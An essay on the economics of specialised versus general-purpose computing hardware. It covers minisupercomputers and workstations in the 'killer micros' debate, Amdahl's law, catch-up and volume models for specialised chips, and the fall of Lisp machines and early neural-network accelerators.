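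The two kinds of computer differed more in how they supplied numbers to the arithmetic units. A vector machine read them from a wide memory divided into many banks. A workstation had ordinary memory and a cache, a small, fast store that keeps copies of recently used data close to the processor. A cache is much cheaper than a wide memory, and it works well if the program reuses the same numbers.

LINPACK uses the same numbers repeatedly. The n=100 matrix takes up 80 kilobytes, and the 735 had a 256-kilobyte data cache, according to the benchmarking organisation SPEC, so after the first pass the processor hardly needed main memory. The n=1000 matrix takes up 8 megabytes, which is too big for the cache. But at that size the rules allowed tuned code, which can divide the matrix into blocks and do a lot of arithmetic on a few of them in the cache before moving on. Both tests therefore make a workstation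 look better than it would on a program that sweeps through a huge array and does one or two operations on each number.

### Amdahl's law

Few real programs consist entirely of vector work. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a program. If a fraction f of the original running time can use the vector hardware, and the hardware makes that part v times faster, then

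speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/v)

If vector hardware is ten times as fast as the scalar processor beside it, a program that is 50% vector code runs 1.8 times as fast as it would on the scalar processor alone. At 90% it runs 5.3 times as fast, just over half the tenfold maximum, and at 99% it runs 9.2 times as fast.

The same reasoning gives the point at which a workstation overtakes a vector machine. Suppose that a workstation runs all code, scalar and vector, m times as fast as the minisupercomputer's scalar processor. The two machines take the same time when

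f = (1 − 1/m) / (1 − 1/v)

If v is 10 and the workstation is twice as fast as the scalar processor, the minisupercomputer is faster on any program with more than 56% vector code. The threshold rises to 83% if the workstation is four times as fast, and to 97% if it is eight times as fast.

Each doubling of microprocessor speed took away another group of customers, starting with those, like many of Ardent's, whose programs vectorised badly. The minisupercomputer makers responded by building faster scalar processors, but this meant competing with microprocessors on the kind of code they ran best.

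### The killer-micro debate

In October 1989, Eugene Brooks of Lawrence Livermore claimed that microprocessors had overtaken custom processors on scalar code, and that the latter were "doomed in this market". As evidence, he reported that a mostly scalar program had run faster on a 40-megahertz i860 with an immature compiler than on a Cray X-MP with a mature one.

One participant, Shahin Kahn, objected that a single-processor X-MP was no longer a supercomputer. He wanted a test on the newest Cray with a program that needed more than 128 megabytes of memory. His request was reasonable, but it concerned large jobs more than scalar speed. Few people disputed Brooks's claim about scalar code.

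McCalpin, who was at Florida State University, thought the claim was true but mostly irrelevant. In his view, supercomputers existed to run long jobs that suited vector hardware. Some of his own programs ran more than 100 times faster on an ETA-10G supercomputer than on a workstation with a 25-megahertz MIPS R3000, a leading microprocessor of the time. He needed hundreds of hours on the ETA for work that would have taken more than a year on the workstation.

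The gap is larger than LINPACK results would have suggested. In Dongarra's table, the ETA-10G is 24 times as fast as a 25-megahertz MIPS machine at n=100 and 63 times as fast at n=1000. McCalpin's programs probably relied more on memory than LINPACK does, and a cache would have helped them less.

The Titan changed his calculation because it was only 20 times slower than the ETA on his programs. A scientist could have a Titan to himself 24 hours a day, and in that time it would do as much as the ETA did in 24/20 = 1.2 hours. Anyone who averaged less than 1.2 hours of supercomputer time a day would therefore get results sooner from a Titan. For the MIPS workstation, the break-even point was less than 15 minutes a day.

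This threshold may be the most useful idea in the debate, because it compares what users got. George Seibel of the University of California, San Francisco, made the related point that hardly anyone had a Cray processor to himself, and that once people shared a machine, they were buying megaflops per dollar like everyone else.

Brooks also made the bolder forecast that microprocessors would take over vector code within five years, because chip makers would build memory that could deliver several numbers at once and sell it cheaply. McCalpin doubted that chip makers would have a reason to. To add two rows of numbers at one pair per clock tick, a processor must read two 8-byte numbers and write one in each tick, which moves 24 bytes. Ordinary programs could not use so much memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processor), so a company that sold chips by the million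 would save money by leaving it out.

LaMaster (1989), in *Re: ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS*, agreed that memory was the obstacle. He worked at NASA's Ames Research Center and had believed until a couple of years earlier that supercomputers were the cheapest source even of scalar computing. He still held that they provided cheaper memory bandwidth and cheaper arithmetic on vector code. He thought that replacing a Cray with microprocessors would require a memory with 32 banks and four ports, built from no more than three types of chip, in a system costing about $100,000.

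Brooks and LaMaster also disagreed about cost. Brooks estimated that a machine with a fast microprocessor was about 70 times as cost-effective as a supercomputer on scalar code, and three to seven times as cost-effective on highly vectorised code. LaMaster redid the calculation with prices for Silicon Graphics computers and found that they cost about the same as supercomputers per floating-point operation. He said even this was a big change from his calculation a few months earlier.

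Brooks was closer, at least on LINPACK. Cray's eight-processor Y-MP cost $20 million and scored 2,144 megaflops at n=1000, or about $9,300 per megaflop. The POWERstation 530, which IBM announced four months after this exchange, cost about $1,020 per megaflop on the same test. The Cray therefore cost about nine times as much per megaflop, but that ratio is too high for programs like McCalpin's, which use caches less effectively than LINPACK does.

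Bob Colwell, who worked at Multiflow, predicted that makers of microprocessor machines would have to either pay for the memory and input/output that made supercomputers expensive or convince users that they could do without all that performance. Multiflow closed five months later. Workstation makers mostly chose to convince users, and many users could in fact do without the extra performance.

### Hamrick's case for memory

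In March 1990, a month after IBM's launch, Hamrick (1990), a Convex employee, took up the argument with Brooks in *Re: Killer Micros and vectorized code*. He argued that the processor accounted for very little of a departmental computer's cost, and that the memory system was the main influence on both its price and its speed. He put the price of Alliant's cheapest new machine at $500,000 and asked how much Alliant could be paying for the eight i860 chips in it.

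Prices from the workstation makers support him. Going by BYTE's figure for production quantities, Sun paid about $179 for the processor in its SPARCclassic, a workstation it sold for $4,295. IBM's POWERstation 520 had the same clock and benchmark speed as the 320, but it cost $27,245, compared with $14,945 for a stand-alone 320. The 520 had a larger disk and more room to expand, including a maximum memory of 128 megabytes instead of 32.

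Weak memory also seemed to hold back fast processors. Philip Naecker, a software consultant, reported in the 1989 discussion that a MIPS machine should have run 12 to 14 times as fast as a small VAX. On simple floating-point routines it ran at about half that speed, which he blamed on the cache and memory.

Hamrick told Brooks to ask Alliant for its n=100 result and see how it changed as the number of processors rose to 28. Dongarra's table from three years later shows why he suggested this.

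| Processors in the Alliant FX/2800-200 | Megaflops, n=100 | Megaflops, n=1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 28 |
| 2 | 10 | 53 |
| 4 | 17 | 94 |
| 8 | 25 | 207 |
| 14 | 31 | 325 |

On the small test, 14 processors were less than five times as fast as one. Amdahl's law fits these results well if the processors can divide 85% of the work among them. On that basis, 28 processors, twice as many as in the largest version the table lists, would have reached only about 36 megaflops.

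On the large test, however, 14 processors were more than eleven times as fast as one, and eight were enough to beat the C-240. Hamrick had chosen the n=100 test, on which Alliant would do worst. Its rules made it a poor test of any machine with many processors, including his own company's. Software also explains some of the low scores. In the same table, one processor of a later FX/2800 with a newer compiler reached 25 megaflops at n=100, about four times the earlier result, although its theoretical peak was only a quarter higher.

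Hamrick's argument is stronger on price than on scaling. Alliant had replaced the expensive custom processors of its old FX/80 with cheap ones, but the new FX/2800 was still an expensive computer. At $500,000, the eight-processor model cost $20,000 per megaflop at n=100, only about a third less than the FX/80's $29,900. At n=1000 it cost $2,400 per megaflop, a little over half the FX/80's figure.

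But the argument helped Convex less than Hamrick hoped, because Convex's own memory did not have especially high bandwidth. By McCalpin's standard of 24 bytes per tick, a vector unit running at 25 megahertz needs 600 megabytes per second. In *Question*, Tighe (1991), another Convex employee, quoted measurements of about 178 megabytes per second for one C-3400 processor and 300 for two. Their colleague McGehearty (1991), in *Long awaited Max memory bandwidth results*, protested that such tests ignored how well Convex's compiler reused numbers already in the processor. The objection was fair, but a cache also gets its speed by reusing numbers. IBM advertised 400 megabytes per second for the 530, but this was a theoretical maximum that real programs would not have reached, so it is hard to say which machine had the better memory for a single processor.

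Hamrick also argued that a workstation on one person's desk might do nothing all night, and he recommended sharing computers until they were busy 50% to 80% of the time. At 1988 prices, a shared FX/80 that was busy 65% of the time cost about $42,000 for each megaflop in use. At 1990 prices, a POWERstation 530 would have had to be idle more than 90% of the time to cost as much per megaflop in use. Some probably were idle that much, but Brooks's solution was to put many microprocessors in one box in the computer room and share those.

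### The later fate of vector computing

Brooks's five years ended in October 1994. By then microprocessors had beaten the minisupercomputer on price for nearly every kind of work and roughly matched its speed. They were still much slower than the largest vector machines. In Dongarra's 1993 table, one processor of Cray's C90 scores 387 and 874 megaflops on the two tests, more than eight times the HP 735's score on each.

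Brooks had also predicted that future supercomputers would consist of hundreds or thousands of microprocessors. McCalpin replied that users who could not adapt their programs to vector hardware were unlikely to manage the harder job of dividing them among a thousand processors. Both were partly right. Intel's Delta, with 512 i860 chips, reached 13,900 megaflops when solving 25,000 equations, slightly more than the best result for a 16-processor Cray C90. With 1,000 equations, it reached 446 megaflops, while the C90 reached 9,715.

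Vector computers therefore lasted longest among users, such as weather and climate centres, who had very large problems, programs already adapted to vector machines and enough money. NEC of Japan kept building vector supercomputers, though nothing comparable survived at the price of a minisupercomputer. NEC's Earth Simulator, with 5,120 vector processors, was the world's fastest computer from 2002 to 2004.

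Vector instructions later returned inside the microprocessor. Brooks had half expected this. He wrote that he objected only to building Cray-like machines from many chips, not to their design, and he thought they would end up on one chip or a few. In 1997 Intel added short vector instructions to its PC processors to speed up sound and video. These handled only whole numbers at first, but later versions handled floating-point numbers and longer vectors. In the widest version, AVX-512, one instruction adds eight pairs of 64-bit numbers, so adding two arrays of 64 numbers takes eight vector additions. By then a chip had so many transistors that the extra arithmetic units cost little, and PC buyers paid for them whether or not they did scientific work.

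Memory took longer to catch up. Most processors with vector instructions still depend on a cache and slow down when a program sweeps through more data than the cache holds. Fujitsu's A64FX is an exception. It is the processor in Fugaku, the Japanese supercomputer that became the world's fastest in 2020, and it combines wide vector instructions with 32 gigabytes of stacked memory in the same package. That memory can deliver about a terabyte per second, which is roughly what LaMaster had asked for, but this kind of memory is expensive, and chips for training AI models now depend on it too.

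## How general-purpose chips overtake specialised ones

By the end of 1992 Hewlett-Packard was selling a workstation almost as fast as a single-processor Convex for perhaps a thirtieth of the price. Some of the difference came from putting the processor on one chip instead of six boards. The number of customers also mattered, because a manufacturer has to recover the cost of a design from the units it sells, and those sales also fund the next one.

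### Spreading the design cost

Design cost is the one-off cost of developing a chip and its software. Leaving selling costs aside, a manufacturer breaks even when

price per unit = manufacturing cost + design cost / units sold

Suppose a design costs $50 million. To cover that cost, the 600 buyers of minisupercomputers in 1989 would each pay about $83,000, while that year's 290,000 workstation buyers would each pay about $170.

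The $50 million figure is only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that one firm made all the computers in each class. At least five firms were selling minisupercomputers. If each had spent $50 million on its own design, design costs would have been about $417,000 per machine. Ten competing workstation designs at the same cost would have added only about $1,700 to each workstation.

Convex's sales allow a slightly more realistic estimate. At 180 machines a year, a design that stayed on sale for three years would have sold 540 machines, and its design cost would have been about $93,000 per machine. That would be 15% of the price of a C-210 and would explain less than a sixth of the price difference between a C-210 and IBM's POWERstation 530. Most of the rest presumably came from building and selling a machine with many circuit boards and a large memory.

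Low sales probably did more damage by limiting the money available for the next design. Suppose the average minisupercomputer sold for $500,000 and the average workstation for $20,000. The 1989 shipments would then have brought in $300 million for minisupercomputers and $5.8 billion for workstations. If both industries had spent a tenth of revenue on design, the minisupercomputer makers would have had $30 million a year between them and the workstation makers $580 million.

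### Catch-up time

How long a specialised chip stays ahead depends on its initial advantage and on how fast each kind of chip improves. Say that it starts out s times as good per dollar as a general-purpose chip. It then improves at a rate of h a year, while the general-purpose chip improves at g. After T years the two are equal if

s × (1 + h)^T = (1 + g)^T

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the catch-up time:

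T = ln(s) / ln((1 + g)/(1 + h))

The simplest case is a specialised chip that its maker never improves, so that h is zero.

| Initial advantage (s) | Catch-up time if g is 48% | Catch-up time if g is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 years | 7.3 years |
| 10 times | 5.9 years | 24 years |
| 100 times | 11.7 years | 48 years |

A specialised chip's hundredfold advantage lasts only twice as long as a tenfold one, because the general-purpose chip's gains compound each year. When the general-purpose chip's annual rate of improvement, g, falls from 48% to 10%, a tenfold advantage lasts four times as long.

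New versions of the specialised chip also prolong its lead. With s at 10 and g at 48%, an h of 30% raises the catch-up time from 5.9 years to almost 18. If h equals g, the general-purpose chip never catches up, and if h is higher, it falls further behind. Design cost therefore affects catch-up time, because a firm that cannot afford a successor to its chip has an h of zero from then on, however good the first version was.

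### Thompson and Spanuth's model

The catch-up formula leaves out how many chips the maker can sell. The working paper *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) combines sales and improvement in one model. They published an article under the same title in 2021. Thompson and Spanuth compare "universal" processors (CPUs) with specialised ones, counting GPUs as specialised.

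In the model, a buyer has a fixed sum to spend on either one specialised chip or a series of general-purpose chips, each better than the last. If a general-purpose chip lasts m years and the specialised chip costs four times as much, the two choices cost the same over a period, L, of 4m years. The better choice is the one that does more work in that time.

The specialised chip runs at a constant speed, s times that of the first general-purpose chip. The general-purpose chips improve at g a year, which Thompson and Spanuth treat as continuous growth at a rate r = ln(1 + g). The two choices do equal work when

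s = (e^(rL) − 1) / (rL)

The right-hand side is the average speed of the general-purpose chips over the whole period, relative to the first one. The length of the period depends on the number of specialised chips sold, N:

L = (m/2) × (1 + F/(kN))

Here F is the design cost of the specialised chip and k is the cost of manufacturing either chip. The 2 comes from assuming that a general-purpose chip's share of its design cost equals its manufacturing cost.

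Thompson and Spanuth assume that buyers replace a general-purpose chip every 4 years, that a specialised chip costs $30 million to design, and that either kind costs $50 to make. On these assumptions, a general-purpose chip costs $100. If the specialised chip sells 83,000 units, each one has to carry about $361 of design cost and costs $411 in all. That is about four times the price of a general-purpose chip, so the buyer must keep it about four times as long, or 16 years. For 2000 to 2004, Thompson and Spanuth use an improvement rate of 48% a year for general-purpose chips. At that rate, the average speed of general-purpose chips over the 16 years is almost 100 times that of the first one, so the specialised chip has to be about 100 times as fast as that first chip to be worth buying. At 8% a year, the rate for 2008 to 2013, it only has to be twice as fast.

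| Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed, 2000–2004 | Chips needed, 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |

Rewriting software adds to the design cost. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that it costs $11 a line, assuming that a programmer earning $75,000 a year, plus taxes and benefits, writes five lines an hour. A program of 100,000 lines then costs about $1 million to rewrite, and Microsoft Office, with 45 million lines, about $500 million. In their model, the number of chips needed rises in proportion to the total fixed cost, so the smaller program would add about 3% to the 83,000 chips, while Office would raise the number to nearly 1.5 million. The cost of rewriting also discourages customers who have switched to a specialised chip from switching back.

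Software had the same effect in the 1980s. In 1988 Bell expected new parallel computers to offer more than ten times the performance per dollar of mainstream machines, but only to customers who restructured their programs.

### Measured and assumed inputs

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement of general-purpose chips | 48%, later 8%, a year | Official US price index for microprocessors |
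| Manufacturing cost per chip | $50 | Intel's costs divided by its estimated sales in 2015 |
| Same manufacturing cost for both kinds of chip | – | Interviews with hardware experts |
| Design cost of the specialised chip | $30 million | Trade-press estimate for an older manufacturing process |
| Life of a general-purpose chip | 4 years | Remark by Intel's chief executive |
| Same profit margin on both kinds of chip | – | Assumption |

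Some of these are easy to adjust. Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of designing a chip for the newest manufacturing process at $80 million, and using that figure would raise the 83,000 to about 221,000.

The rate of improvement matters most, but it is harder to settle. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2015), in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, estimated that quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 43% a year from 2008 to 2013, while the official index fell by 8% a year. The published version (2017) traces the difference to Intel's price lists. The official index follows the price of each chip over time. Intel cut the list price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of release, but it cut the price of only about a fifth of those introduced after 2009 that quickly. When list prices don't change, the index can miss that a new chip offers more for the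 same money.

Flamm (2020) disagrees in *Measuring Moore's Law*. He found that price declines slowed for memory chips and custom chips from contract manufacturers, as well as for Intel's processors. He concluded that the unchanged rate found for Intel was probably a statistical artefact of leaving relevant chip features out of the calculation. His evidence covers more kinds of chip, which makes a real slowdown more likely, though the official 8% may still exaggerate it. Byrne and his co-authors also measured performance alone, on standard benchmarks, and found that its growth slowed from about 60% a year in the 1990s to 29% a year from 2004 to 2013.

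The choice of rate greatly affects the result. For a market of 83,000 chips, the specialised chip must be twice as fast at a rate of 8% and about fifteen times as fast at 29%. If prices really fell by 43% a year, so that the same money bought 75% more performance each year, it would have had to be more than 1,000 times as fast.

In their original calculation, Thompson and Spanuth mistakenly treat the 48% annual fall in prices as a 48% annual rise in performance per dollar. A buyer who pays 52 cents for what used to cost a dollar gets 92% more for the money. At 92% a year, a hundredfold speed-up would have needed a volume of about 152,000 chips to pay for itself, instead of 83,000, and a twofold speed-up would not have paid for itself at any volume. The correction strengthens their conclusion that specialising was hard in the early 2000s, but their exact thresholds are unreliable.

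A more basic weakness is how long buyers would have to keep the specialised chip, which is 82 years in the case with 15,000 chips and a hundredfold speed-up. Nobody would plan on that. A company with thousands of chips can replace both specialised and general-purpose chips every four years, and can run several cheap general-purpose chips in parallel instead of one expensive specialised chip. The specialised chip is then worth buying if its speed advantage is greater than its price disadvantage on the day of purchase. With the other inputs unchanged, this requires about 3,000 chips for a hundredfold speed-up, 32,000 for a tenfold one and 200,000 for a twofold one. For large buyers whose work divides easily, big speed-ups therefore justify a specialised chip at much lower volumes than Thompson and Spanuth calculated, though small speed-ups may require higher volumes.

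### The cycle of sales and improvement

So far g has been a fixed number, but it depends partly on sales. Thompson and Spanuth draw on the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, who in 1992 described how sales of a general-purpose technology can fund its improvement. The first buyers, such as armed forces, need the product enough to pay a high price. Manufacturers use that money to make it better and cheaper, which attracts new kinds of buyer, whose money funds the next improvement. Intel spent $183 billion on research and factories in the decade to 2017, with much of the money coming from PC buyers.

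Software and skills strengthen the cycle. Bell's *Future Computing Environments* (1993) listed lower manufacturing costs, larger software sales and a supply of trained users and programmers among the advantages of microprocessor-based computers over mainframes. Each additional workstation made writing programs for workstations slightly more worthwhile, and those programs helped sell more workstations.

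A technology can be general-purpose without starting this cycle. Around 1918 Hamilton-Beach sold a "home motor" for $11.50 that could drive a sewing machine and other household appliances, while a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. Manufacturers now fit a different motor to each product, from a 4-watt hand-held fan to a 1,400-watt blender. One standard model might have served every appliance if powerful motors had become cheap quickly enough.

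The cycle can also reverse. When chips improve more slowly, customers replace them less often. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were keeping PCs for five to six years instead of four. Lower demand leaves less money for the next generation, just as each generation becomes more expensive. Thompson and Spanuth found that the cost of a leading-edge chip factory had risen by 11% a year over 25 years, while total chip sales had grown by about 5% a year. The number of companies with such factories fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by 2014–2016. Some of the remaining customers then find specialised chips more attractive, and when they switch, there is even less money to improve general-purpose ones.

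There is good evidence for each step of the cycle, but less that each step causes the next. Physical limits would have slowed the improvement of general-purpose chips even if every customer had kept buying them. *Technology trends in computing hardware and their impacts on high-performance scientific computing* (Hanindhito, Fathi and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes the growing reliance on GPUs and specialised hardware to these limits. Contract manufacturers such as TSMC of Taiwan also weaken the cycle, because they make general-purpose and specialised chips in the same factories. A customer who switches from one to the other may still be paying for better manufacturing, which benefits both kinds of chip.

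### Testing the formula on the minisupercomputer

The LINPACK results for 1,000 equations give rough values for g and h. Workstations' speed per dollar rose about 50% a year between early 1990 and late 1992. For Convex's single-processor machines, it rose between 2% and 15% a year from 1988 to 1991, depending on which estimate of the C-3810's price is right. Convex's processors got about 30% faster each year, but higher prices offset most of that gain.

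So g was far above h on price. But the workstation was already cheaper per megaflop when IBM launched the POWERstation in February 1990, so it had caught up by then at the latest. Convex's sales kept growing for another year, so the formula gives too early a date for Convex's decline when applied to price alone.

Comparing the speeds of whole machines gives too late a date for the minisupercomputer's collapse. The eight-processor Convex C-3880 was about seven times as fast as the HP 735 workstation. Workstation speeds were rising by about 40% a year, so a workstation would have needed about six years to catch up even if Convex had stopped improving its machines. Convex lost its independence well before then. Its customers switched to workstations before one could match its largest model, because many could divide their work among several workstations or accept a slower machine that they did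 not have to share.

Convex eventually began improving its machines faster, with the C4 offering up to twelve times the speed per dollar of the C3 it replaced. But by then the company was too far behind on price.

The formula fits the largest vector machines better. In *Ultracomputers*, Bell (1992) estimated that supercomputer clocks were getting faster by no more than about 14% a year, and he had projected 60% a year for microprocessors. A Cray C90 processor was about eight times as fast as the HP 735. At those rates a microprocessor would have needed about six years to catch up, and longer if Cray also added arithmetic units to each processor, as it had in the C90. Large vector machines did survive longer, even though Bell estimated that they cost four to ten times as much per peak operation as a workstation chip.

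### Buyers who would not wait

The model and the formula compare work per dollar, but some buyers care more about when they get a result. Astrophysicists at the University of Tokyo built a series of computers called GRAPE, short for "gravity pipe", that only calculated the gravitational forces between bodies such as stars. An ordinary workstation ran the rest of the program. Data always took the same path through a GRAPE chip, so nearly all its transistors could do arithmetic, whereas most of a microprocessor's transistors served to make the path flexible.

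Fukushige, Hut and Makino report in *High-Performance Special-Purpose Computers in Science* that GRAPE-4, which cost about $2 million, reached a peak speed of just over one teraflop, or a million megaflops, in 1995. The first general-purpose computer with similar speed was Intel's 9,000-processor machine, which cost about $50 million and was complete in late 1997. With a 25-fold advantage in cost and g at 48%, the catch-up time is about eight years. The two-year head start also let the group run simulations that no general-purpose computer could yet handle, including one that followed 128,000 particles around a pair of black holes at the centre of a galaxy.

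In *Ultracomputers*, by contrast, Bell argued that the American government would be foolish to pay up to $300 million for a teraflop parallel computer, because one would cost about $30 million three years later. He was too optimistic about the date and the price, but his reasoning was sound for anyone who could wait.

General-purpose hardware eventually caught up with GRAPE too. According to *Hierarchical N-body simulations with auto-tuning for heterogeneous systems* (2011), chips became too expensive for a single research group to manufacture, and GPUs then offered the same capability at much lower cost. Gamers had paid for much of their development, so this case fits the economic model closely.

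Development time was another danger. *GRAPE-6* explains that the designers of a later model assumed fast workstations and network adapters would stay expensive, so they built their own network. By 2003 a PC that cost less than $2,000 was about as fast as the best workstations. General-purpose chips keep improving while engineers design a specialised rival, and the catch-up formula can account for this. With g at 48%, a design that would be ten times as good today would be only 4.6 times as good after two years of development. Google needed 15 months to develop its first TPU, which would have reduced a tenfold lead to about sixfold.

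### Large buyers and absorbed features

In the 1980s, no single customer bought enough minisupercomputers to pay for a new design. Cloud companies can pay for a new chip without sharing the cost, and they control much of the software that has to change. In *Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), James Hamilton of Amazon Web Services recalls that in the 1980s he thought specialised hardware was "crazy". He still thought it made no sense for a job that runs on twenty servers, but saw it as almost a duty for one that runs on several hundred thousand. Amazon was already installing hundreds of thousands of custom chips a year.

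A large buyer may also want to avoid paying a supplier's profit margin. Hamilton noted that Nvidia's K80, a GPU board, had a launch price of $5,000, and guessed that Google's first TPU cost less than $100 including its board. That comparison sets a retail price against a manufacturing cost and leaves out Google's design work, so it overstates the TPU's cost advantage. But it shows why the assumption of equal margins matters. If general-purpose chips carry a high margin, a specialised chip can be worth designing even for a modest speed-up. The supplier can respond by cutting its price, which Thompson and Spanuth's model does not allow for.

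The size of the speed-up is disputed. Thompson and Spanuth quote Nvidia figures that put GPUs at 5 to more than 35 times the speed of CPUs, depending on the program. They also mention that researchers at Intel, which sells CPUs, found an average advantage of only 2.5 times after tuning the CPU software properly. Both companies had a commercial interest in the result, but the difference matters. When g is 48%, CPUs would take about two years to catch up if the speed-up is 2.5 times, and about nine years if it is 35 times.

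General-purpose chips can also narrow the gap by adopting a rival's best features, as PC processors did with vector instructions. Hamilton points out that these processors once left floating-point arithmetic to a separate chip or to software, but now include circuits for it and for encryption. This works only if the feature is small enough not to raise the price for buyers who don't need it.

### Conditions for displacement

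Mass-market chips are likely to displace specialised ones when most of the following conditions hold:

- **Other buyers pay for the design.** People who have no interest in the specialised work buy enough of the mass-market chips to cover their design cost and fund new versions.
- **The mass-market chip improves faster.** Its performance per dollar has to grow more quickly than its rival's, and for long enough to cancel the initial advantage.
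- **The specialised chip's customers cannot fund a successor.** A few very large buyers can be enough to prevent this, even if the total number of customers is small.
- **The cheaper chip can do the whole job.** The comparison has to include memory and the connections between chips, and use real programs with well-tuned software on both sides.
- **Moving the software costs less than the hardware saves.** This includes retraining programmers as well as rewriting code.
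- **Buyers can wait or divide the work.** A customer who needs the fastest possible result on one large problem may keep paying for specialised hardware long after it has become the more expensive way to calculate.

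## AI hardware that general-purpose machines have already displaced

Buyers gave up the Lisp machines of the 1980s, and then the neural-network chips of the early 1990s, for more general computers. The AI chip start-ups founded from about 2014 had to compete with GPUs that kept improving. General-purpose hardware played a part in all three cases, but so did falling demand, poor management and lack of money, and histories often fail to separate these causes.

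### Lisp machines

In the 1970s, AI researchers wrote many of their programs in Lisp, a language designed for handling symbols and lists. A Lisp variable can hold a number, a piece of text or a list, and its type can change while the program runs. The computer therefore has to check the types of two variables before adding them, which took extra instructions on an ordinary computer of the period.

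A Lisp machine kept the type next to the data. In the original 32-bit design, four bits of each word formed a tag that gave the type, and the other 28 held the data. An addition went like this:

1. The processor fetched both words with their tags.
2. It added them as whole numbers and checked the tags at the same time.
3. If both tags stood for whole numbers, it kept the sum.
4. If not, it threw the sum away and ran a routine for the right type, or reported an error.

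The common case took one instruction. Tags also helped with garbage collection, the automatic recovery of memory a program no longer uses, because they let the hardware distinguish a memory address from a number.

*Symbolics, Inc*, a student paper from MIT by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, cites an example from the 1979 thesis of Tom Knight, who built one of the first Lisp machines. A short program for calculating factorials took up 160 bits on Knight's machine and 576 on a PDP-10, the DEC computer that AI laboratories shared. The later commercial Lisp machines had a bigger advantage on some operations. Russell Noftsker, the chief executive of Symbolics, said that passing a message between two program objects took 3.5 microseconds on one of the company's computers and about 1,000 on a conventional one, but he conceded that a well-written database would run faster on a VAX.

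Symbolics and its smaller rival LMI (Lisp Machines Inc.) grew out of MIT's AI laboratory around 1980, and Texas Instruments and Xerox later sold Lisp machines too. Symbolics led the market. Its product sales reached $101.6 million in the 1986 financial year, then fell to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988.

By then, better compilers allowed Sun's workstations to run Lisp well enough for many programmers. In 1988 the workstations started at $14,000, while Symbolics charged from $36,000 to $125,000 for its machines. Weinreb, a Symbolics co-founder, recalls in *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* that new Lisp software for conventional hardware was not quite as good as his company's, but good enough for most purposes.

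One trick was to put the tag in the lowest bits of an ordinary word. If the tag for whole numbers is two zero bits, the computer stores n as 4n. Since 4a + 4b = 4(a + b), an ordinary adder produces a correctly tagged sum. The compiler still had to insert instructions to check the tags, but it could omit them where the programmer had declared the types. Sun's SPARC processor, introduced in 1987, also had an add instruction that checked those two bits. This feature added very little to the cost of a chip that Sun was selling for many other kinds of work.

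Symbolics had far fewer customers to pay for its designs. David Moon, one of its engineers, told Graylin and colleagues that the days when selling 3,000 machines a year was a big success had been ending. If a design costs $50 million, as in the earlier example, spreading that cost over 3,000 machines adds about $16,700 to each, which is more than the price of the cheapest Sun.

Demand was also shrinking. Many customers depended on grants from DARPA, the American military research agency, which cut its AI funding in the late 1980s. Graylin and colleagues attribute much of the boom and bust to the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme, but Weinreb thinks they should have said DARPA in general. He also describes a backlash around 1988 against expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Some of these had been worth the money. American Express used one that ran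 on Symbolics machines and had a return on investment of 45% to 67%, according to a thesis on AI companies that Weinreb cites, *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999).

Symbolics made matters worse by spending twice the industry average on research and development, designing its own monitors, and signing long leases on offices and a factory it turned out not to need. Its main machines came out one and two years late. Customers who wanted only its much-admired software had to buy the hardware as well.

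Competition from workstations fits the dates better than the backlash against expert systems, which came too late to explain the first fall in sales, in the year to mid-1987. The loss of DARPA money then made recovery much harder. Bad management can explain why Symbolics did worse than it might have, but not why LMI, Xerox and Texas Instruments also gave up. Weinreb recalls that only one software firm, the design-software maker ICAD, ever built a product that ran solely on Symbolics machines. Other firms' customers wanted computers that could also run their other programs.

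*The Lisp Machine* (Withington, 1991), written at Symbolics, still argued in July 1991 that reports of the Lisp machine's death were exaggerated. Symbolics went bankrupt less than two years later.

### Neural-network hardware of the early 1990s

By 1990 many AI researchers had turned from rules to neural networks, and both start-ups and large electronics companies were designing chips for them. Intel's ETANN, which Mark Holler of Intel included in a 1990 table of neural chips, was analogue, meaning that it did its arithmetic with electric currents instead of binary digits. The CNAPS, from Adaptive Solutions of Oregon, and Siemens' SYNAPSE-1 were digital. *SPERT-II*, a 1995 Berkeley paper by Wawrzynek, Asanovic and colleagues, describes the limits of both.

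| System | Design | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| ETANN | 64 artificial neurons and 10,240 weights on one chip | Precision of about 6 bits, and training had to happen elsewhere |
| CNAPS | 64 simple processors per chip, all carrying out the same instruction | Narrow connection to memory outside the chip |
| SYNAPSE-1 | An array of matrix-multiplying chips with ordinary memory | Needed several boards and extra processors, so it was complex and expensive |

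Tech Monitor reported that a $55,000 CNAPS system with 256 processors would train NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, in six seconds. According to the company, a Sun-type workstation took over four hours, which would make the CNAPS about 2,400 times as fast.

Omondi and Rajapakse, in *Neural Networks in FPGAs*, distrust such figures. They say typical comparisons did not specify the rival computer properly, or pitted a neural program running on almost bare hardware against a processor slowed by layers of other software. They think carefully tuned programs on ordinary processors could perform very well.

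Wawrzynek and colleagues made a fairer comparison when they tested their own accelerator, the SPERT-II, a vector processor on a card that plugged into a Sun workstation. They hand-tuned the workstation code they compared it against and used a real speech-recognition network with 1.6 million weights. Storing those weights alone would have taken about 158 ETANN chips or 13 CNAPS chips.

| Large speech network | SPERT-II | IBM RS/6000-590 | SPARCstation 20 |
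|---|---|---|---|
| Training (million weight updates per second) | 78.7 | 17.2 | 4.18 |
| Running (million connections per second) | 276 | 45.1 | 11.3 |

The accelerator trained this network about 19 times as fast as a mid-range workstation and 4.6 times as fast as a top-end one. These gains are useful but far less than a thousandfold. On small networks, the three computers performed similarly.

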